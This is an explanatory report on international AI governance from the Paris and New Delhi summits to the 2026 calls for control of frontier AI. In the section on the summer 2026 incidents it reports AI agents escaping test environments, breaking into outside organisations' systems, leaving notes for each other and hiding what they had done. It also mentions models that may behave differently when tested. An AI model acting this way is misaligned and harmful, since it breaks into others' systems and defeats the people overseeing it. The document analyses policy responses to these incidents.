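The United States never gave an official reason for refusing to sign the declaration. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly objected to its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* also mentions reported American concerns about the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". These reports are consistent with the administration's wider politics and with Vance's speech, but they rest on unnamed sources.

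Britain said it agreed with much of the statement, but that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). In July, after a question in the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter. She added that Britain had signed other agreements, on sustainability and cybersecurity, at the summit.

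The British complaint describes the text fairly, since the declaration has no passage on national security. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. A government can usually endorse a weak declaration without losing anything and press for a stronger one next time.

Many observers suspected Britain was following the United States. Downing Street denied this and said it was "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal and mentioned the chance to keep working closely with "our US partners". Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought the refusal risked Britain's credibility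 on AI safety.

The official explanation became less convincing a year later, when Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is even vaguer about governance and security than the Paris statement. Britain may have had other reasons to sign, such as its relations with India, but if vagueness about security had been a decisive objection in 2025, it should have been one in 2026.

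### Investment and the "missed opportunity"

The most concrete results in Paris were financial. Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment in AI in France over the next few years, including money from the United Arab Emirates for a huge data centre campus. Von der Leyen launched the InvestAI plan, which would add €50 billion to the €150 billion that a group of European companies and investors had pledged. Macron advertised France's nuclear electricity with the phrase "plug, baby, plug", a play on Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill".

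Current AI, a new foundation for public-interest AI backed by nine governments, started with $400 million. That is less than 0.5 per cent of the sum Macron announced for French industry.

In a statement that Anthropic published, Dario Amodei, the company's head, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". He predicted that AI systems might be comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would be by 2030. He wanted the next summit to concentrate on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on economic disruption, and on security risks, including terrorists using AI to make weapons and models acting against their users' wishes. He asked governments to enforce transparency about AI companies' safety plans and to help measure models' dangerous abilities, with outside testers involved.

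This request was more specific than anything in the Paris statement. It also came from a company with commercial interests, and part of it would have been hard to pursue at this summit because China was taking part. Amodei wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, partly by controlling the supply of chips.

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that the statement was weak, did not address security threats and was a step backwards for international cooperation. He blamed its weakness for the refusals to sign. His institute had urged countries not to sign. His explanation fits the reason Britain gave, but hardly fits the position of the United States, which reportedly thought the text contained too much.

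The summit disappointed many of the people who cared most about present harms, as well as many who cared most about extreme ones. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies (*'Devoid of any meaning'*, 2025) that the leaders had neglected existing harms and the unequal position of smaller countries that depend on large technology companies. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique complained that nobody had agreed on what words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable" meant. She said the signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights.

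### The New Delhi declaration

India held the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the first in the series to be held in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. An exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors ran alongside the leaders' meeting. India also set a Guinness World Record by collecting, in 24 hours, 250,946 pledges to use AI responsibly.

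Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) noted that many people hoped the New Delhi summit would help "middle powers", countries other than the United States and China, shape AI and share in its benefits. Observers expected the declaration on Friday, but it appeared late on Saturday.

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) officially lists 92 endorsers of the declaration: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Earlier totals of 88 and 91 are lower because countries kept joining, most recently Colombia. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed it, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. A declaration that all these governments could accept was unlikely to require much of any of them.

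Most of the declaration is about spreading the benefits of AI through affordable access, training, research and energy-efficient systems. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Governments generally "take note of" the projects it describes, including a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and a collection of successful AI uses that other countries could copy. The declaration does not say who would pay for any of these projects.

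One of the summit's working groups was on "safe and trusted AI", but the matching heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI", and the word "safety" does not appear. The governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also supported the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of technical tools, tests and good practices that could help countries with few specialists of their own. But the declaration does not mention that a model might help somebody make a biological weapon, or that people might lose control of a model.

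AI companies made two new promises in New Delhi, called the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One covered sharing data on how people use AI, and the other covered testing how well models work in under-represented languages and cultures, as described in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Neither addressed severe risk. The companies' Seoul promise to stop work on models they could not make safe enough remained in place, but the governments in New Delhi did not ask for anything to strengthen it.

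The change is easiest to see in what each summit's text says about severe or catastrophic harm. For Seoul, the table uses the ministers' statement, which is more specific about such harm than the leaders' declaration.

| Text | Closest wording | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Harm from frontier AI, deliberate or accidental |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | "severe absent appropriate mitigations" | Risks such as help with weapons or evading human oversight |
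| Paris statement, 2025 | "risks of AI to information integrity" | False or misleading content; nothing on severe harm |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | "potential security aspects" | Not explained; no mention of risk or harm |

The models had become much more capable over the same period, so the weaker wording can't be put down to a shrinking problem.

### Three explanations for the change

**The hosts' industrial interests** best explain why the Paris summit gave less room to extreme risks. France wanted to be the leading AI country in Europe and had a national champion in Mistral AI. CSIS pointed out that inviting more than 100 countries made consensus much harder but helped France attract interest and investment. A summit about catastrophe would have been poorly suited to attracting them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model that was reportedly much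 cheaper to develop than its Western rivals, which encouraged other governments to think they could still catch up. Macron said in his speech that Europe should simplify its regulation and move faster.

India had similar reasons. The New Delhi summit brought in more than $250 billion of infrastructure pledges and $20 billion for advanced technology companies, according to Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026). Indian developers used the event to launch their own models.

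Industrial interests cannot fully explain the change, though. Britain and South Korea also had AI companies to promote, and they hosted summits that produced clear language about severe risk. Sunak had decided that leading on safety was good for Britain. Macron and Modi chose differently, and the summit series has no secretariat or standing agenda that could have kept attention on severe risk.

**The change of US administration** matters less for Paris than the coverage of Vance's speech suggests. EU governments formally approved the statement on 5 and 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union, and Vance spoke on 11 February. American negotiators had some time to influence the drafting after Trump took office on 20 January, but the final text was full of language they reportedly disliked, including in the title, which they would presumably have changed if they had controlled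 the wording.

American influence on the New Delhi summit is more plausible, although the evidence is indirect. The Paris statement uses the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" and refers to gender equality, human rights and a long list of UN and other international initiatives. The New Delhi declaration omits all of these and instead includes phrases about "respecting national sovereignty" and enabling innovation. This time the United States signed. India's drafters may have dropped the Paris wording to win American support, or the Indian government may have preferred the new wording anyway. Either way, a host that wants the United States to sign has little reason to insist on a passage about catastrophic risk after the American vice president has mocked the subject.

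**The demand for access** was genuine. In his Paris speech, Modi called for access to AI for everyone, "especially in the Global South". Companies in a few countries own most of the strongest models, and many governments fear that their citizens will pay for AI without any say in it.

But governments could have met this demand without dropping severe risk, since the Bletchley Declaration had covered both subjects. One sentence would have been enough to preserve the declaration's warning of catastrophic harm in Paris or New Delhi.

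Open models, whose weights anyone can download, create a conflict between access and safety. They appeal to a country that does not want to depend on an American or Chinese company, because its own engineers can adapt and run them on local computers. But, as participants at Bletchley had pointed out, a developer cannot withdraw an open model that proves dangerous. The signatories in Paris listed open models among their "solutions", and those in New Delhi praised open-source applications, but neither group discussed this danger in its text. Governments that wanted open models may not have been eager to raise it again.

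### The argument over inclusion and focus

Part of the strong case for the wider agenda is about who has the right to decide. Ten mostly rich countries and the EU agreed the leaders' declaration at Seoul, and together they are home to roughly one in seven of the world's people. A pandemic that started with AI-designed instructions would spread beyond their borders and would probably do the most harm where hospitals were weakest. People who would bear the risk have a claim to be heard on how much of it is acceptable, and so do people who might lose access to useful technology because of the rules.

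The later summits did better by this measure. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries to endorse the Bletchley Declaration, and none joined the Seoul leaders' declaration. Seven African countries endorsed the Paris statement, and 12 are on the New Delhi list. That list does not include Nigeria or South Africa, which both endorsed the Paris statement.

Legitimacy also has practical value. If governments ever agree on limits for the most dangerous AI systems, developers could move to countries that have not joined. Those countries will have little reason to cooperate if a small group of countries wrote the rules, particularly if the rules protect that group's companies from competition. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent. Most states gave up the option of building nuclear weapons, and in return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and were promised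 help with it. An AI agreement might need a similar bargain, and discussing access to AI would be a sensible place to begin.

Supporters can also say that the added topics are serious. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp run AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that studies automated decisions. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they credited the summit with putting AI's sustainability on the international agenda and expected it to stay there. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the shift away from the earlier emphasis on "AI safety", though they thought the summit had missed its chance on governance. The promise in New Delhi to test models in more languages may even help prevent misuse, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might not refuse it in a language its developers have barely tested.

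One objection to the broader agenda is that the summits gave up their one distinctive purpose, addressing extreme risks, for subjects that other organisations already covered. The Paris signatories themselves named many of those organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD, the G20 and the African Union. Bletchley had been the first meeting of its kind at which the American and Chinese governments both accepted that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits, because so little had come of this one and the UN and other existing bodies could do the work. They probably would not have said this about a summit that was doing something no one else did.

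The number of countries involved also weakened the texts. Galissaire said that when so many countries draft something together, they often look for "the smallest common denominator" and end up with platitudes. Language on severe risks is especially likely to be lost this way, because any government that dislikes the subject can object, and few others will hold up a whole declaration to save a sentence about a danger that has not yet happened.

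The legitimacy argument is a convincing reason to invite more countries, but a much weaker reason to stop discussing severe risk with them, since they would suffer from a catastrophe too. The earlier summits had also found ways to combine broad participation with discussion of severe risk. Bletchley had a broad declaration and a smaller meeting on testing, and Seoul had separate texts for leaders and ministers. France and India could have kept a small group working on thresholds while everyone else discussed access and energy, then shared the group's results with the full summit.

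The wider agenda also did not achieve much of what it set out to do. An invitation to a summit does not by itself give participants influence over a company in California or Hangzhou. In New Delhi, chief executives had their own roundtable with government leaders, and critics complained that trade unions and human rights groups had nothing equivalent. The governments that most wanted affordable access to AI got a charter that they could "take note of", but it did not require any supplier of chips or models to lower prices.

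## What have world leaders called for since the AI incidents of summer 2026?

Since the AI incidents of summer 2026, world leaders have called for independent experts to test the most capable models, for companies and governments to share reports of serious incidents, and for people to stay in control of AI. Some also want an international institution to bring governments together when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. These calls returned to the extreme risks that the Paris and New Delhi summits had largely left out. Like the summit declarations, they are not binding. Governments have signed two of the texts setting out these calls, but neither the United States nor China was listed as a signatory to either text when it was published.

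### The incidents and the warnings

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that the agents left notes for each other and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic's model breached three companies' systems after a configuration error gave it internet access.

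These disclosures gave leaders the evidence that the 2023 extinction statement had lacked, and some of the events matched the signs of severe risk that ministers had listed at Seoul. But Anthropic's case began with a human mistake, so a sceptic could attribute it to ordinary carelessness that better-isolated tests would fix. Carelessness explains less well why OpenAI's agents went beyond the tasks their testers had set and tried to hide it.

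In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other firms asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. They wanted governments to be able to "buy time" if AI systems began improving themselves faster than people could understand or control, but they did not ask for a pause.

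The employees turned to governments because they thought no company could slow down by itself. Each lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but a lab that did so alone would fall behind its rivals and change little. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance of this above 10 per cent. Four days later Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, to check safety practices and report misbehaviour. He also wanted companies to coordinate the pace of development and governments to cooperate on it. Sam Altman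 of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call to slow down.

The warnings continued through the autumn. More than 400 scientists published a letter in October. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay on pacing, and Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own essay.

Unlike the extinction statement, the measures that executives proposed in 2026 would slow their companies down and give them less privacy, so the warnings are harder to dismiss as marketing. The forecasts could still be wrong. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that no test can confirm, and AI researchers in Norway disagreed about both the risks and the pace, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

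### The September call

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), at UN headquarters in New York on 21 September. The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They also cited warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

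The launch list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may be why Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries.

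The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India were not on the list. France was also missing, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out, although it appears to have joined later. Few of the companies that build the most capable models are based in the countries that signed, so most of those countries could influence the companies only as customers or as regulators of their own markets.

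The leaders asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. The leaders addressed this request to companies and did not promise a law requiring it, so a company that required its own staff to test every model could claim to have met the request for mandatory testing.

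A rule that required tests only at release would have come too late to stop the summer's break-ins, which happened during testing, before any decision about release. It would also come too late when a lab uses an unreleased model to help build the next one. Evaluators who worked inside the lab throughout training, as Amodei had proposed, might notice both problems.

The leaders asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. A government that cannot test a model has to trust the company that sells it or another state's testers. These requests combine the poorer countries' demand for access, which had dominated the New Delhi summit, with a concern about severe risk.

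The leaders' most ambitious request was for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Agreeing to explore an institution would not commit states to founding one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the call established no new agency or global testing regime, and that the leaders did not specify any thresholds.

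The leaders did not ask for AI development to slow either, even though they published the text in the same month as the executives' appeals. Støre went a little further in the press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). He said development of the most advanced models had to proceed at a speed that let people keep control of it. Stubb said countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice.

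In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), a reply to the leaders' call, Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, demanded immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement. These limits would restrict what labs do internally, which the leaders had not tried to do.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch objected that people were losing control of the companies, not of the technology, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate, and companies could carry on undisturbed in the meantime. He wanted the EU and the US government to enforce existing European law and the laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions.

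Spielkamp is right that enforcement could begin sooner than any new institution. It would also give companies a strong reason to isolate their tests properly. But hacking laws usually require proof that a person intended or knew about the break-in, which is difficult to show if an agent did something its testers had not asked for. Existing laws also do little about a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. Governments could enforce the laws they have while they negotiate, and the September call does not prevent this.

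### What would make a capability threshold work?

A threshold that triggers a meeting of states would be new for AI. Unlike the limits that companies promised at Seoul to set for themselves, it would have a consequence outside the company, since other governments would learn that a model had crossed it and would meet.

For this to work, governments would first have to agree on something testers can measure. Suppose they decided to meet when a model could copy itself onto an outside computer, without human help, in at least half its attempts. Testers would need common rules on which tools the model could use, how long it had and whether its safeguards were switched on.

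Chance also affects test results. A model that succeeded in nine of 20 attempts would score 45 per cent, just below the threshold, but with so few attempts its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 66 per cent. Testers would need nearly 400 attempts to narrow that range to about five percentage points either way. Governments would therefore have to decide in advance how much uncertainty is enough to treat a model as having crossed the threshold. A model might also behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested.

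They could avoid some of these difficulties by measuring the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Computing power is easier to measure than ability, and a government can estimate it before training ends. But it is a poor guide to any particular skill, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of calculations. It would work better as a way to choose which models to test than as the alarm itself.

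Somebody would then have to run the tests and report the results. If only the developer did this, it could delay a report that might hurt its business. If only the home government did, it might want to keep a powerful new ability secret, especially one useful for cyberattacks. An international institution would need its own access to the model or to a testing body that other states trusted. It would also need a deadline for reports and a way to announce that a model had crossed a threshold without explaining how to reproduce the danger.

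Verification would be much harder for AI than it is for the IAEA, whose inspectors deal with physical material that they can weigh and seal. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. A model's weights, by contrast, are a file that somebody can copy in secret. Inspectors would probably have to watch the large data centres where models are trained, and states would have to allow this.

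The proposal is more practical than a threshold that forces a halt because it only requires a meeting. A false alarm would take up a few days of ministers' time, while missing a real danger could be very harmful, so governments could set the threshold low. But if it triggered a meeting every month, ministers would soon stop coming. Governments would also need to prepare, for example by agreeing beforehand that the developer would suspend release until the meeting ended. Otherwise a company could launch the model while ministers were still talking.

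### The UN Security Council meeting

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, quickly supported the September call and repeated its proposal for an institution almost word for word. On the day of the launch, he also welcomed a brief from the UN's independent scientific panel on AI about the risks of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). He encouraged experts from the labs and from AI safety institutes to work with the panel. Guterres had described uncontrolled AI as one of three existential risks, alongside the climate and inequality crises, according to the Finnish press release.

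Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all* (2026). The Council deals with threats to international peace, and its decisions can bind all UN members, unlike AI summit declarations. But its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can each veto a decision, so the Council is unlikely to impose any limit that either government opposes.

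A day later, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute issued a statement titled *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). He welcomed the calls at the UN for pacing, coordination and help for countries that lack expertise, and added that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. His complaint is reasonable, because labs can't learn from a UN speech what to change immediately. The executives' appearance was still useful because ministers who had read about the warnings second-hand could hear them from the people who decide how quickly the models develop.

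### The Paris Call

On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. Macron, who had used the February 2025 summit to promote France as a place to invest in AI, now warned of "real risks to our collective security" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirmed a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

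As of 10 November, six countries had signed Macron's text: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All but France had been on the launch list of the September call, so the text added little to the number of governments asking for action. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but had not signed. The US, whose treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, had not signed either, and nor had China.

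Macron's main achievement was to get ten companies to sign. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Some reports mention seven companies, which is the number whose executives attended. The French presidency presented the text as the first to bring together such commitments from companies in support of a coordinated international response. That description is generous, because companies had already made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024. Only five of the 20 companies that eventually joined those commitments signed the Paris text. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign it, nor did any Chinese developer.

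ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers of advanced models promised to publish what they know about their systems' abilities, limitations and risks. They also promised to strengthen their internal oversight, build in mechanisms to interrupt a model's operation, and help qualified independent experts evaluate the models.

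A shutdown mechanism is fairly simple for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can cut off access or stop the machines. It is much harder for a model running elsewhere. Two of the signatories, Mistral and Hugging Face, distribute open models, which they cannot switch off once other people have downloaded them. A developer also could not switch off a model that had copied itself to other computers, which is one of the situations where people would most want a shutdown mechanism.

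Governments, developers and researchers also agreed to create a common framework for evaluating risk, particularly from cyberattacks, from nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and from loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. This could help outsiders compare models. At present, if two labs describe their tests differently, an outsider can't easily tell which model is more dangerous or whether either lab left out an unfavorable result.

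The signatories promised to improve early warning of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and to study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to give whistleblowers secure channels for reporting systemic risks without fear of reprisal. They also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders, which would matter to a company's insurers and investors even if regulators never inspected it.

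CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacked enforcement power, as Stanciuc reported. The text supports this criticism because it sets no shared limits on risk, so an evaluator could find a model dangerous without anyone being obliged to stop it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's communiqué specified no timetable or sanctions.

Macron's own summary was mild. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) gave his third priority in English as "holding those who develop models accountable", but the French verb he used, *responsabiliser*, is closer to getting developers to take responsibility.

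Outsiders can check some of these promises, which is the best answer to CeSIA. Journalists can see whether a company has published its test results, and an evaluator can say whether it received access. This defence would be stronger if the signatories had set a date, because without one a company can always say it is still working on its shutdown mechanism. The defence also doesn't address the companies that stayed away.

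### Andy Burnham's four guardrails

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made his proposal to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament, on 30 November. Reports from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had briefed him in a letter, and conversations with the heads of AI labs had convinced him that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. He warned that recursive self-improvement was bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

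Burnham wants countries to agree on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

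Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of its agenda and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He also offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

The guardrail on human control is the most important and the furthest from being a rule. Developers do not yet know how to guarantee that a very capable model will do what people want, so a law could not simply require that guarantee. A regulator would have to check specific things instead, such as whether staff can halt an automated research project and whether they review its results before the next stage begins. The guardrails on openness and outside checks are much closer to ordinary regulation, such as the rules governments already apply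 to medicines and aircraft.

Burnham was more direct than the September signatories about recursive self-improvement, but none of his guardrails limits it. A lab could hand most of its research to AI systems and argue that its staff could still step in. If Burnham believes that AI that builds itself is the tipping point, the compact will need to define how much of this research people must supervise, and what a lab must do if people can no longer follow it.

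The three written proposals overlap a good deal:

| | September call | Paris Call | Four guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published** | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| **Who signed** | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, and the head of the European Commission (launch list) | Six countries and ten companies (as of 10 November) | Nobody; a British proposal for a G20 agreement |
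| **Who did not** | United States, China, Britain, Japan and India; France at launch | United States, China, Britain and Japan; Google, Meta and xAI | Not yet open for signature |
| **What companies must do** | Test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access | Publish known risks, allow outside evaluation, build shutdown mechanisms | Keep AI controllable, disclose risks, report incidents quickly, allow outside checks |
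| **What governments must do** | Coordinate standards, share incident reports, widen access to expertise | Build a common evaluation framework, protect whistleblowers, clarify liability | Agree on the guardrails and keep the public informed |
| **What body they propose** | A possible international institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states | A possible mechanism for cooperation on incidents | None; the AI Security Institute offers standards and expertise |
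| **What they leave undefined** | The thresholds, and who makes testing mandatory | Risk limits, timetable and penalties | How to judge human control, and what happens if it fails |

All three proposals include independent evaluation and incident reporting, so agreement on those two looks achievable. They differ mainly on what should follow a bad result. Only the September signatories proposed bringing governments together in response, and none of the proposals would require anyone to halt a model.

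### Can Britain deliver without Washington and Beijing?

The United States and China may not agree to Burnham's plan. The two countries are home to most of the leading AI developers, and both belong to the G20, which works by consensus. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that a White House official had already said Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. If either government refuses the compact, Britain will have to weaken it or sign it with a smaller group.

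Britain endorsed neither the September call at its launch nor the Paris Call, though Burnham took part in the November meeting and had spoken in September of brokering a global agreement. He may have wanted to avoid commitments that would limit him as a broker. Still, other leaders could fairly ask why they should hurry to support a British text when Britain had passed over two similar ones.

Supporters of the plan reply that Burnham has not asked for a new oversight body, so the American objection does not directly rule out his guardrails. They also point out that the host of a G20 summit leads the drafting, and that Britain persuaded both powers to endorse the same text at Bletchley Park. Britain's AI Security Institute can also help governments that have no testers of their own. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, similarly said he signed the September call because countries had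 to keep finding practical ways to build common ground.

Common tests and incident reports would be useful even without the United States and China. Companies that want to sell in many countries would have a reason to follow one set of standards, and Britain has some direct leverage because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. But a smaller agreement could not deal with the race that the labs' employees described, because limits on recursive self-improvement would achieve little if they left out the American and Chinese developers most likely to develop it.

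Even friendly governments may not want uniform rules. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews. Her position would allow shared tests, but perhaps not a shared decision about which models are too dangerous to release.

Burnham's timetable is another weakness. The Manchester summit is due on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after he said nations had to come together urgently. If he is right about the tipping point, AI systems could change a great deal before leaders sign anything. Britain could use the Geneva AI summit in June to settle parts of the compact earlier, or ask willing countries to adopt the reporting rules at once.

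As of 4 December, the United States planned to host the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December, with 34 countries expected, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). The leaders therefore have no joint position on Burnham's guardrails yet. AI is on the agenda, but the host has shown more interest in removing rules than in writing new ones. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes a programme built around deregulation, abundant energy and technological innovation.

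## What do the United States and China accept, and what do they refuse?

The United States and China have agreed to discuss the risks of advanced AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither has accepted any limit on what its developers may build. The US government rejects international control of AI and relies on existing law and voluntary promises from companies. China supports international rules if countries write them within the UN. It objects to rules that a smaller group writes without China, and to anything that would hold back its development.

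Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so the two governments' positions limit what the September call, the Paris Call and Britain's proposed compact can achieve.

### The American rejection of global governance

On 22 September 2026, the day after Finland and Norway launched the September call, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would take no part in any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said his government would "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

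He also announced that US documents would call the technology "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" made it sound fake, and he ridiculed warnings that it could "kill us all", MeriTalk reported in *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. The new name can cause confusion, because American officials now use it for all AI, including ordinary chatbots, while researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability.

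Trump did accept in the speech that "we have to be careful" (RedState's *Trump* (2026)). He said the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies would watch the technology and step in if necessary. Two days later he wrote on social media, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026)). Prosecutors can deter people who use AI for fraud or hacking, but they usually act after the harm is done. They cannot find out before a release whether a new model could help somebody make a weapon.

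Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the United States had taken steps to keep AI development safe, so there was "not a reason to pause" it or constrain it with new global structures, according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). Those steps included working with the labs on testing, setting up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for security flaws, and clarifying which laws apply to harmful uses of AI. He wanted each country to regulate AI for its own people.

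The administration held this position before the summer's incidents. In New Delhi in February, Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI" and argued that bureaucratic oversight would stand in the way of a better future (The Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*). He instead offered countries "AI sovereignty", which meant owning and using the best available technology without trying to build all of it themselves. Much of that technology would be American, and the White House's summary, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), lists AI exports alongside sovereignty. The administration therefore has a commercial reason as well as a principled one to oppose a global regulator, which could restrict what American companies sell abroad.

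Relying only on national law is a problem because an AI system can cause harm in one country while its developer works in another. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that, on the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics. Whatever laws Australia passes, it cannot inspect a laboratory in California before an agent causes harm.

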